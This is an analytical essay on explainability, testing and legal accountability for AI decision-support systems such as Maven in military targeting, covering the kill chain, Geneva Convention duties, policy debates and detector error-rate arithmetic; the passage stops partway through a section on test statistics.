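# Explainability and verification as conditions for accountable AI support in military targeting

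## How AI decision support fits into military targeting

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data and offer assessments or recommendations to people who decide on the use of force. Armed forces use these systems to search satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports for possible targets, rank them by importance and suggest a weapon for each. People then approve or reject the recommendations. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and Palantir develops. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) classes Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender as the same kind of system.

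Computers helped with military decisions long before the current wave of AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The formula is fixed, so the same inputs always give the same answer. Newer systems use machine learning, which adjusts a program to fit patterns in a large set of examples. No one writes down the rule such a program uses to distinguish a rocket launcher from a timber lorry, so it can't be looked up when the program makes a mistake.

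Nadibaidze and colleagues also sort the systems by what they do. Some describe (here are the vehicles on this road), some predict (this man probably belongs to an armed group) and some prescribe (strike this launcher before that one). Many do more than one. The difference matters greatly to the person checking the output, because anyone with the image can compare a description against it, while checking a prediction about a man's loyalties requires other evidence.

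### The kill chain

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a possible target to assessing the results of a strike. The usual American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. Staff find a possible target, fix its position, and track it if it moves. In the "target" step, they carry out legal checks, decide whether to attack and with what weapon, and get approval. In the "engage" step, a unit fires, and staff then assess what the strike did.

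Targeting is less orderly in practice than in doctrine. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several countries' doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission, and assessing the attack. They point out that a decision to use force can originate in any of the first three. For example, an analyst who adds a building to a target list helps shape a strike that someone else approves days later.

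How long the chain takes depends mostly on whether planners knew of the target beforehand, as they do in deliberate targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the US cycle for planned air strikes, which runs for 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the flying day. Developing and nominating targets takes about 24 of those hours and produces a single prioritised list. Nominating a target means proposing an object or person for attack, before approval. Planners then match each target to a weapon, and each weapon to an aircraft, a crew, tankers and escorts. About 12 hours before flying starts, they issue the order for every sortie of the day. Staff have done much of the list-making in spreadsheets and slides, and the versions at different commands become inconsistent. *Beyond Targeting* lists such version errors among the possible causes of harm to civilians and friendly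 troops, so the case for better software rests on safety as well as speed.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear outside the plan, such as a launcher that drives out of a shed and may be gone within the hour. Air forces keep only a few aircraft on call for these targets. Everyone involved has to finish their checks before the target moves away.

### One target, step by step

In this invented example, an enemy crew parks a mobile missile launcher under trees at the edge of a village while a US corps headquarters searches the area. Most of the example follows two accounts of Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) draws on interviews with users and developers. In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer who worked on refining the software, describes his own unit's practice. Both describe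 the system roughly as it stood in 2023, and the screens will have changed since.

AI decision support begins with data feeds. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Maven combines satellite imagery, drone video, intelligence reports and maps. At this stage the system produces a common store of data, and the user sees a map with layers to switch on and off. The map's contents depend on the user's role and security clearance, as Probasco notes, so two officers considering the same launcher may see different information.

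Object-detection software trained on images of launchers, towed guns, radars and ships processes each new satellite image and marks whatever resembles one of those classes. Each detection consists of a place, a label and usually a number for the strength of the match. According to Chabrier-Montijo, the whole staff can see the marked image in real time. An analyst accepts or rejects each detection, and those decisions are used to improve the model. A detection records only a resemblance, so it doesn't show whether the object is a decoy, whether it still works or who is in nearby houses.

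The next step is fusion, in which the software combines reports from several sources. It may link the satellite detection to a radar image from the night before and to a drone's video of a vehicle on the same track, then show the person one symbol in place of the three reports. The symbol is better evidence than any single report if the link is right, but if the vehicle in the video was a tractor, it is weaker evidence than it appears, and only someone who opens the underlying reports will find out.

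The staff then check the launcher against three documents that the commander approved in advance. One lists the kinds of target that matter most, another sets the standards that information about a target must meet, and the third specifies which targets to attack, how and when. A launcher that passes joins a ranked queue in a part of Maven called the Target Workbench. Blanchard and Bruun observe that a system which prioritises targets influences which ones its users see and concentrate on. Targets low in the queue can therefore go unseen without anyone having rejected them.

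For weapon pairing, the software compares the target with the units in range and suggests those best able to engage it. The officer then chooses among them. The choice depends on the effect the commander wants (stopping a building's use for a day requires a different weapon than destroying its contents) and, in this village, on how far the houses are from the trees.

The request then goes up the chain of command to the approving officer, who sees the nomination and whatever supporting material the staff have attached. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco state that once a person has approved, Maven passes the target data and the fire order to the artillery's control system without anyone retyping them. After the strike, analysts judge the damage from new images, and Maven stores their assessment.

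Much of the time saved probably comes from removing these hand-overs. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Copying coordinates by hand between systems is slow and invites mistakes, but it also meant that another person saw the target each time.

An analyst can recognise a launcher by its appearance, but when the candidate target is a person, the machine's output may be a score. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the monitoring group Airwars made with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional man whose phone enters a watched area and sends a text that software translates as "launching soon". Another program rates his likelihood of belonging to the opposing army at seven out of ten, which meets the threshold, based on his calls, online contacts and camera sightings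 near a base. The analyst cannot read the dialect, has three minutes, and skips part of the evidence. This is an illustration by critics, so it can show how such a design might fail but not how often that happens. The basic method is realistic, however. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that flag a person when data on his daily habits correlate with those of existing suspects.

### From drone video to language models

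Project Maven began as a way to analyze video from American drones, which were recording far more than analysts could watch. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite a figure of over 4 million hours by 2019. In 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo creating the team that became Maven and put Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel with a background in intelligence, in charge. Before the end of that year, intelligence units were using the software in operations against Islamic State. Google, an early contractor, did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018.

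Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a history of the project, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor wanted more than faster video analysis and that much of his fight was to get AI beyond the intelligence branch and directly to the people running operations. He found a partner in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice. According to the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises began in 2020 as a tabletop event in the headquarters basement. The first trial of Maven that August went badly. Developers and soldiers then reworked the software in 90-day rounds, and by 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting. Probasco reports that a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war.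 That comparison measures efficiency and doesn't show how many of the targets were correct.

Large language models came later than object detectors and work differently. An object detector takes an image and returns labels from a fixed list. It can miss a launcher or mistake a lorry for one, and testers can count both kinds of error on images where they know the answer. A large language model learns from text and produces text, such as a summary of forty reports, a translation or an answer to a planner's question. It has no fixed list of outputs, and it can write a fluent sentence that none of the reports supports. Manson reports that US forces used both kinds of tool in Maven during the 2026 war with Iran, and that the language model was Anthropic's Claude. Breaking Defense put consumption during the air campaign at 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day, a figure that does not separate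 targeting from the staff's other paperwork.

Summaries also take more work to check than detections. An analyst can check a detection by looking at the picture, but to check a summary she has to read the reports it was supposed to save her from reading.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that responsibility for Maven was split in 2022. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency received the computer-vision models, and the Pentagon's chief AI office received the text functions. A March 2026 memo ordered that oversight of the whole system move to the AI office.

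By then Maven was spreading fast. A five-year contract in 2024 covered thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or field, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). *Beyond Targeting* cites 20,000 active users in 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's figures of about 50,000 for January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The March memo also directed military leaders to make Maven a program of record, which is meant to give it stable funding, by the end of the fiscal year. Every combatant command already had the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves. Many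 of these users don't work on targeting, since the Pentagon now also runs logistics, readiness and budget data through Maven.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI; some classifications include landmines. A decision-support system gives its output to a person, who decides on each particular attack. Blanchard and Bruun point out that if an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, the mistake leads directly to an attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake in a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes it and acts on it. The safety of decision support therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the system's output.

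The line between the two depends as much on a system's settings as on its hardware. The US Patriot air-defence system selects a target and, in manual mode, an operator decides whether to fire at it. In automatic mode, the system fires by itself. Maven's underlying software can also come close to the line. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, written for the defence publisher Janes after talks with Palantir in May 2026, reports that a user can automate parts of the software so that an operator approves a target and the system makes the rest of the connection from sensor to weapon.

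Such a set-up still has a human in the loop, in the sense that no attack goes ahead until a person approves it. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that having a human in the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement. An officer who approves every nomination in two seconds would satisfy the definition.

### Four safeguards and two meanings of "verify"

Blanchard and Bruun list the familiar weaknesses of military AI: people cannot easily see how it reaches an output, it depends on good data, it tends to fail in settings unlike those it was built for, adversaries can deceive it, and it can be biased. Most proposals for accountable use combine four safeguards against these weaknesses.

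System testing means checking, before and during use, that a system meets its specification and works for its purpose in real conditions. For the launcher detector, testers would measure how many launchers it finds in images it was not trained on, how many lorries it wrongly marks as launchers, and how both numbers change in snow or smoke. Probasco recounts that soldiers noticed a detector getting worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. She also found operators switching algorithms off when accuracy dropped. Both responses are encouraging, but they depended on someone noticing the drop in performance.

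Bias reduction needs separate treatment because average performance can hide bias, meaning systematic error in data, labels, models or use that falls unequally on certain people, places or objects. A detector trained mostly on desert images may perform well overall but badly in villages. A score that counts phone calls to fighters will also flag their relatives and mechanics. Developers can widen the data, correct the labels and measure errors for each group, and commanders can forbid uses where the errors stay high.

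Explainability is the degree to which people can be told, in terms they can use, why a system gave a particular output. For the launcher, an explanation could highlight the part of the image that most influenced the label. For the man with the phone, it could list the calls and sightings behind the seven he was given. A clear explanation can still misdescribe how the system produced the output, so its fidelity, or how closely it matches that process, also needs checking.

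The other safeguards depend on human review, because a person has to use the test results and the explanation. The reviewer needs the authority to reject the system's output, and enough time and information to have a reason for doing so. The best-known failure of human review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

Engineers and lawyers use the word "verify" differently, which causes confusion. To an engineer, verification is the part of system testing that compares a system with its specification. In law, target verification is a check, before an attack, that a particular target is a lawful military objective. Even if the detector is right about 95 of every 100 objects it labels as launchers, somebody still has to check the object under the trees, because it may be one of the other five or a real launcher that its crew wrecked and abandoned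 last week.

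## What law and policy require of a targeting decision

The duty to check the launcher under the trees comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and contains the most detailed rules on attacks. The United States and Israel haven't ratified it, but both accept the core of these rules as customary law, which binds every state. The treaty doesn't mention computers and places its duties on people. Article 57 addresses those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, so an analyst who builds a target list may have duties as well as the officer who approves it.

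### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A working launcher meets both conditions, but destroying a wrecked and abandoned one offers no military advantage. A barn can become a military objective only if the enemy uses it or intends to use it for military purposes, such as hiding the launcher.

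Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Firing a rocket counts as direct participation and selling bread to the man who fires it doesn't, but states and lawyers disagree about many cases in between. Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt, and Article 52 sets a similar presumption for places such as houses and schools. Neither article gives a percentage, and nothing in the treaty settles whether a score of seven out of ten, like that of the fictional man with the phone, leaves too much doubt. The answer depends on what the score measures and what share of people with that score turn out to be fighters.

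The rule of proportionality, also in Article 51, applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both quantities are forecasts, and they have no common unit. If the launcher is about to fire on a town, destroying it may justify a risk to the nearby houses that would be excessive if the launcher had no missiles left, even though the blast would be the same.

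Article 57 sets out the steps these rules require. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm excessive. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit, and where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. States generally read "feasible" as whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. Better software can arguably increase what this standard requires, because an officer who can open the images behind a nomination with one click will find it hard to argue that looking at them wasn't feasible.

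Courts judge these decisions by what the commander knew or should have known at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg applied this standard to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. The pursuit didn't come in the strength he feared, but the tribunal acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real to him. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia put more weight on what a commander should have known. In its trial judgment on Stanislav Galić, who led the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in his position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected.

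An honest mistake is therefore not automatically a breach, but a commander who ignores available information can't plead ignorance. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, applied the same standard to AI in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a May 2026 CNN report by Lyngaas. He was discussing a US strike on an Iranian elementary school in February, and it was not yet clear whether AI had played any part. He expected investigators to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and, by extension, on the output of any AI system involved.

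### The argument that commanders need an explanation

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that commanders can't properly carry out these duties with software whose outputs nobody can explain to them. A system may be opaque, he writes, because its owner keeps it secret, because its users lack the training to understand it, or because its workings have no counterpart in human thought. He expects military systems to have all three problems and considers the third the most serious. A neural network, the kind of program behind most recent advances in AI, produces its output through millions of calculations, and an engineer who traced them all still wouldn't find the kind of reasons people give one another.

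Sullivan then considers the role of explanations in law. Police officers have to justify arrests, and government agencies have to justify regulations. In war, whether an act is legal often depends on whether the explanation a state or soldier gives for it is true. Sullivan applies this idea to each of the duties in turn.

On distinction, Sullivan concedes that software may well recognise targets more accurately than people do. His doubts start with civilians who may have joined the fighting. According to the US Navy's handbook for commanders, international law does not define direct participation in hostilities, so combatants have to make an honest determination from all the relevant facts available. Sullivan thinks this is difficult for a commander who does not know what the software's output is based on.

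His objection is stronger for proportionality. Software may estimate civilian harm well, but the military advantage of a strike changes with the course of the war and the commander's plans. Canada describes the test as an "honest and reasonable expectation" that the attack will contribute to the commander's aims, and Germany holds that no abstract calculation is possible. If a system has already weighed harm against advantage inside its model, the commander can't know how, and has lost control of a judgement that the law assigns to a person. Precautions raise a simpler difficulty. Sullivan argues that to verify a target, the commander has to know which information made it a target and how much weight each piece was given.

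If he is right, putting a human in the loop achieves much less than governments suggest, because the person who approves the strike cannot assess what she is approving.

However, the commander may lack either the evidence about the target or an account of how the model used it. She can judge from the satellite image whether the object is a launcher without knowing why the network marked it. For the man with the phone, she needs the calls and sightings behind the score, and she would also want to know that the score would drop to two without one badly translated text. Sullivan's argument is therefore much stronger for predictions about people than for detections of equipment. His point about proportionality applies in full only to a system that does the weighing itself. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that commanders already use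 systematic methods to estimate the damage from a strike. A program that estimates how many people are in the nearby houses leaves the commander to decide whether that number is excessive.

### Opaque sources that commanders already trust

Commanders have long relied on sources they can't fully inspect. An officer who acts on an intercepted call trusts a translator she has never met and a receiver she may not understand. If she acts on an informant's tip, she may not be told his name. Such reliance isn't considered unlawful in itself, and it is reasonable if the source has usually been right in similar conditions and other sources agree. On this reasoning, a detector with a measured error rate could be a better source than an analyst whose errors no one has counted.

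That seems right as an answer to anyone who wants commanders to understand a model's inner workings, but less convincing as a reason to do without explanations altogether. An officer can ask an analyst why he thinks a man is a fighter, and may learn that the analyst is guessing. An analyst's mistakes also tend to affect only his own work, whereas every headquarters that uses a model gets the same mistakes.

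The reply also assumes that the source's reliability is known, and an accuracy figure from one place may not hold in another. Suppose that a detector flags 90 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of lorries. On a military road with equal numbers of each, about 99 of every 100 flags will be right. In a farming valley with one launcher for every thousand lorries, the same detector will produce about eleven false flags for each true one. A commander in the valley who has heard only that the system is 99 percent right is relying on a figure from the military road. She needs a test result for places like the valley. Explanations cannot replace that result, but they help with individual cases, for instance by showing that the detector reacted to a long tube that her staff recognise as irrigation pipe.

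### Wood's case against relying on explanations

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, takes the opposite side from Sullivan in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024). He doesn't identify any class of military system that needs to give explanations while in use, and for many systems he thinks the question doesn't arise. Missiles that home in on radar signals, anti-tank munitions that react to vibration or sound, and guns that shoot down incoming missiles mostly contain no AI. A soldier who can predict when they will and won't work knows enough to use them responsibly. Many of the systems that do contain AI are simple enough to understand. Others are opaque but are used where he expects few mistakes about the target, such as software that flies a fighter jet in a dogfight.

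The remaining systems are opaque and could misidentify a target. If such a weapon operates without supervision, an explanation is useless during the mission because nobody is there to read it. The designers cannot supply a useful one beforehand either, because a list of the angles, temperatures and lighting conditions that might affect the system would be either incomplete or too long to use.

Where a person does supervise or approve, Wood accepts that explanations could help but worries more about the harm they could do. A short explanation may leave out the factor that caused an error, and a full one may take longer to read than combat allows and require an engineer's training to understand. He also expects armed forces to draw the wrong lesson from explainable systems. They may conclude that any soldier with general training can operate them, or treat explainability as a "check box" that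 makes deployment acceptable.

Wood would rather have each system work with a dedicated handler, as a combat assault dog does. The handler can't read the dog's mind but has learned when it will misbehave. Wood can similarly distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including one that means Buddy has found food. A written description such as "faster and more frantic" wouldn't be enough for a stranger, who doesn't know what Buddy's normal sniffing looks like. Wood's military example is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook for an Iranian fighter and shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. He attributes the disaster to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, and he doubts that more explainable software would have addressed the cause.

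Wood does value explanations in the laboratory. Engineers who can see why a system chose a target can correct its training and find the fault faster after a malfunction. He wants designers to build in explanations for these purposes wherever they can.

Wood's warnings about misleading explanations apply to decision support too, but the dog handler is a poor model for it. Wood writes mainly about weapons, and he assumes that their makers act in good faith and set them to miss targets rather than hit the wrong ones. A handler spends years with one animal, but Maven has far too many users for such pairings, and an update can change a model's behavior overnight. These users can't get to know the system the way Wood knows Buddy, so they depend more on what the screen shows them about the case at hand.

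### Required, useful or sufficient

People who call for explainable military AI may mean that the law requires explainability, that it helps show reasonable care, or that it is enough to make someone accountable. The evidence for these claims varies considerably.

The treaty doesn't mention explanations, so Sullivan has to infer a legal requirement for them from the duties to judge and to verify. Those duties clearly require the commander to have facts about the target and good grounds for trusting their source. An explanation is one way to provide these, but often an image or a second sensor is enough. If the commander has only a score about a person, however, and nobody can say what went into it, it's hard to see how she has done everything feasible to verify the target. She would need either an explanation or other evidence that is strong enough without the score.

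The case for explanations as evidence of care is stronger. Investigators can much more easily answer Corn's question about the school, whether reliance was reasonable, if they can see what the officer saw. Salmanowitz also expected explanations to help earlier, when officers decide which tasks to delegate to a system. If officers had tested a weapon in simulation and studied its explanations first, later failures could be traced to those who delegated the task. Explanations can also count against an officer, for example if the screen showed that a nomination rested on one translated text and he approved it anyway. All these uses of explanations depend on their fidelity, since a plausible but inaccurate explanation could make careless reliance look careful.

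Explanations are not enough for accountability. Salmanowitz, who was optimistic about explainable AI, wrote that it would not "single-handedly ensure" the legality of autonomous weapons. An attack that breaks the rule of proportionality remains unlawful however well the software explains its output, and somebody still has to investigate the strike and answer for it.

### NATO, the Political Declaration and US policy

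Governments have written some of these ideas into policy, with less and less emphasis on explanation. NATO went furthest with its first AI strategy, in 2021, which made "Explainability and Traceability" a core principle and called for military AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The word "appropriately" leaves open how much understanding is enough and who needs it. NATO recommitted itself to the principle when it revised the strategy in 2024 but, as Sullivan points out, set no goals for achieving it.

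The non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States and several other countries adopted in November 2023, does not mention explainability. Its signatories commit to developing systems with "methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation that are transparent and auditable". An auditor could therefore approve the training data and the paperwork without learning why the finished model flagged a particular truck. Sullivan suspects that the success of ChatGPT and similar systems encouraged governments to develop first and worry about explanations later, and that many officials believe more accurate models have to be less explainable. More charitably, the drafters may have asked for something engineers can deliver, since engineers can document a neural network's training data but still find it much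 harder to explain each output faithfully.

In the United States, the main document is a 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, still in effect in May 2026 according to Lyngaas. It requires that designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't specify what level is appropriate, and it isn't obvious that a map which ranks targets for a staff to consider counts as a weapon system. Pentagon guidelines from 2020 apply similar wording to officials' use of AI in general. Wood counts the Pentagon among the bodies that treat explainability as a relevant factor, which is much weaker than making it a condition for approving a strike.

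Legislation doesn't fill the gap. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions and their consequences but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain the military may use AI. Some Democrats in Congress have demanded to know whether AI contributed to the school strike. The Pentagon responds to such concerns by saying that an AI tool's operator and the operator's commanders are accountable for using it lawfully. This position establishes who will be blamed but doesn't specify what the software must show an officer before she acts.

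### The 2026 talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Their review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The convention works by consensus, and the conference didn't agree to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the members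 settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The process doesn't appear to cover decision support in which a person approves each strike. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft from December 2025, describes the weapons as able to "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The experts kept revising the draft until September 2026, but after the conference News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) still described the subject as weapons that attack without anyone having to approve the strike. Maven falls outside that description as long as an officer approves each target.

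The boundary could still matter to users of such software, because a change of settings could bring a system under the December draft's rules. Under the draft, a weapon isn't exempt merely because an operator set the parameters of its targets. If a commander approved a category such as "launchers in this valley" and the system then found and struck them by itself, the draft would apply.

The experts' dispute over wording also concerns explainability. The December draft called for "understandable human-machine interfaces" and for measures against automation bias and bias in data, but didn't mention explainability. A later draft did, along with predictability and traceability. In a United Nations transcript of the talks, one delegate welcomed the addition for making the text more legally consistent. The group removed these terms before adopting its final report on 4 September. Human Rights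 Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

Part of the idea survived. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the agreed measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is close to Wood's position, because a soldier can anticipate what a weapon will do without knowing why. The requirement would also suit an autonomous weapon better than a targeting map, because a map has no effects of its own and the officer using it needs to know whether a particular nomination is sound.

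Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways states could deal with decision support. States could add it to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or leave it to existing law and general discussions of military AI. If they added it to the talks, they could draw on a decade of work about human control, but they would have to widen a definition they have only just agreed. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organisation that promotes the law of war, called the definition in the July 2026 draft workable and urged states not to weaken or narrow it. A separate process could focus on what Blanchard and Bruun see as the particular legal danger of decision support, which is that people rely on it too heavily in legal assessments and become passive approvers.

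## Testing an AI system before it is used

A commander can't judge whether it is reasonable to rely on a launcher detector until she knows how often it is wrong in conditions like hers. Testers have to measure that error rate. Their work starts before developers write any software and continues for as long as anyone uses the detector.

### From specification to retesting

Testers first need a specification, a written statement of what the system must do, where, and how well. For the launcher detector, it would list the vehicle types, satellites, terrain and weather, and the highest rates of missed launchers and false flags that the commander will accept. Without those rates, testers can't judge whether the system has passed. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, gives the example of an augmented-reality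 headset that the US Army ordered from Microsoft. A 2022 audit found that officials hadn't defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing it in battle. In 2023, a congressman disclosed that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment. The programme had cost about $1.5 billion by then.

Next, testers collect images like those the system will process in use and label what each one shows. They keep these images from the developers, because a model can score well on images used to develop it. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that data about combat is scarce, which makes suitable images hard to get. Even images from a real war can be difficult to score, because nobody may ever establish what a blurred shape under a tree was. Testers don't have this problem on a training range, where they know which objects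 are launchers because their own side parked them there.

Laboratory tests then compare the detector with its specification. They are cheap to repeat, and testers can add haze or blur to see when performance drops. But testing one component in a laboratory doesn't show how it works with the others, and Maven has many connections between different companies' products. Toh and Ayoub describe a US Navy exercise off California that used drone boats from one contractor and autonomy software from another, Anduril. The Navy struggled to coordinate the boats and called a safety stand-down. Anduril said it later fixed the mismatch.

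In trials with operators, soldiers use the whole system at a realistic pace on tasks where the testers know the answers. The testers score the decisions that the soldiers reach with the software's help. A detector's error rate alone doesn't show how dangerous it will be in use, because analysts may catch a poor detector's false flags or stop checking a better one's output. Probasco and colleagues recommend judging the person and the software as a single system, and requiring operators to pass an examination before they take part in lethal operations.

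Lawyers also have to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. Each state does its own review and doesn't have to publish it. The United States isn't bound by the article but reviews its weapons under its own rules. The lawyers need the test results because a weapon's error rates partly determine whether soldiers can direct it at military targets.

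It is less clear whether the article covers software that only advises. Software that shapes which objects an army attacks is arguably part of its method of warfare. But a map or spreadsheet harms nobody by itself, and few states would agree to a legal review of every staff tool. A state could avoid the argument by reviewing any system that nominates targets, whatever it calls the system.

An official then approves the system, ideally only for the conditions that the tests covered. Probasco and colleagues suggest that commanders specify the time, place and context in which their forces may use it. Authority to operate, which is easy to misread, is the official certification of security that software needs before it may run on a military network. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, stress that this certificate concerns the risk to the network. A detector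 could therefore receive it without having been shown to distinguish a launcher from a lorry.

Once the system is in service, units have to watch for drops in performance. Soldiers noticed informally that Maven's detector got worse as the weather changed. Probasco and colleagues recommend that units recertify regularly and send performance figures to data scientists and testers. Every update also requires retesting, because retraining a model to fix one error can introduce another. For example, a detector retrained to recognise launchers in snow may become worse at telling them from lorries on sand.

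### Assurance cases

The official who approves the system needs a way to combine these results, such as an assurance case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. Engineers write similar documents for aircraft and nuclear plants.

The main claim for the launcher detector might be that analysts who use it on clear daytime images of farmland in one region will nominate a civilian lorry no more than once in every hundred nominations. This depends on the smaller claims that the test images resemble the region, that the detector met its limits on those images, that the analysts rejected enough false flags in trials, and that somebody is responsible for noticing when performance drops. Each claim needs evidence, such as a test report, and a list of the assumptions behind it.

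If the unit moves to the mountains, anyone with the document can see that the claim about the images no longer holds and that the main claim therefore fails too, although the evidence about the analysts may still be valid. Readers could not tell this from a single overall score.

The people who write an assurance case usually want approval, and they can collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, an older form of assurance case, had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the work had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. An assurance case deserves much more trust if someone independent has tried to find flaws in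 it.

### Sensitivity, false positives and precision

Testers describe a detector's errors with several rates that people often confuse. Sensitivity is the share of military vehicles that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of civilian vehicles that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged vehicles that are military, which is what an analyst looking at a flag wants to know.

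Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent searches an area with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military. It flags 18 of the 20 military vehicles and 49 of the 980 civilian ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Civilian | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags are correct, so precision is 27 percent. The other 49 flagged vehicles are civilian. The detector's false-positive rate is only 5 percent, but there are so many civilian vehicles that the false flags outnumber the correct ones.

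Accuracy, the figure officials and reporters quote most often, can hide this. If it means the share of all vehicles that the detector classifies correctly, this detector's accuracy is about 95 percent, which is lower than the 98 percent a program would score if it never flagged anything.

In this example, reducing false positives would improve precision more than raising sensitivity would. If developers raised sensitivity to 100 percent, precision would rise only to 29 percent. If they cut the false-positive rate to 1 percent, the detector would flag about ten civilian vehicles and precision would reach about 65 percent. Developers can usually reduce false positives by requiring a stronger match before the software flags an object, but the detector then misses more launchers. A launcher that goes undetected may be used to kill people in a town. An analyst who catches a false flag loses some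 time, but if she doesn't catch it, a lorry driver may be killed. Engineers can describe this trade-off, but the commander should decide how to balance the risks.

Precision also depends on the mix of vehicles, which is why the detector that did well on the military road did badly in the farming valley. A test report therefore has to state the mix, and commanders have to estimate what it will be in their own area. All these rates are averages, so they can hide bias.

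### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, it would have a 99 percent chance of passing each trial, but only about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300. Testers therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 percent.

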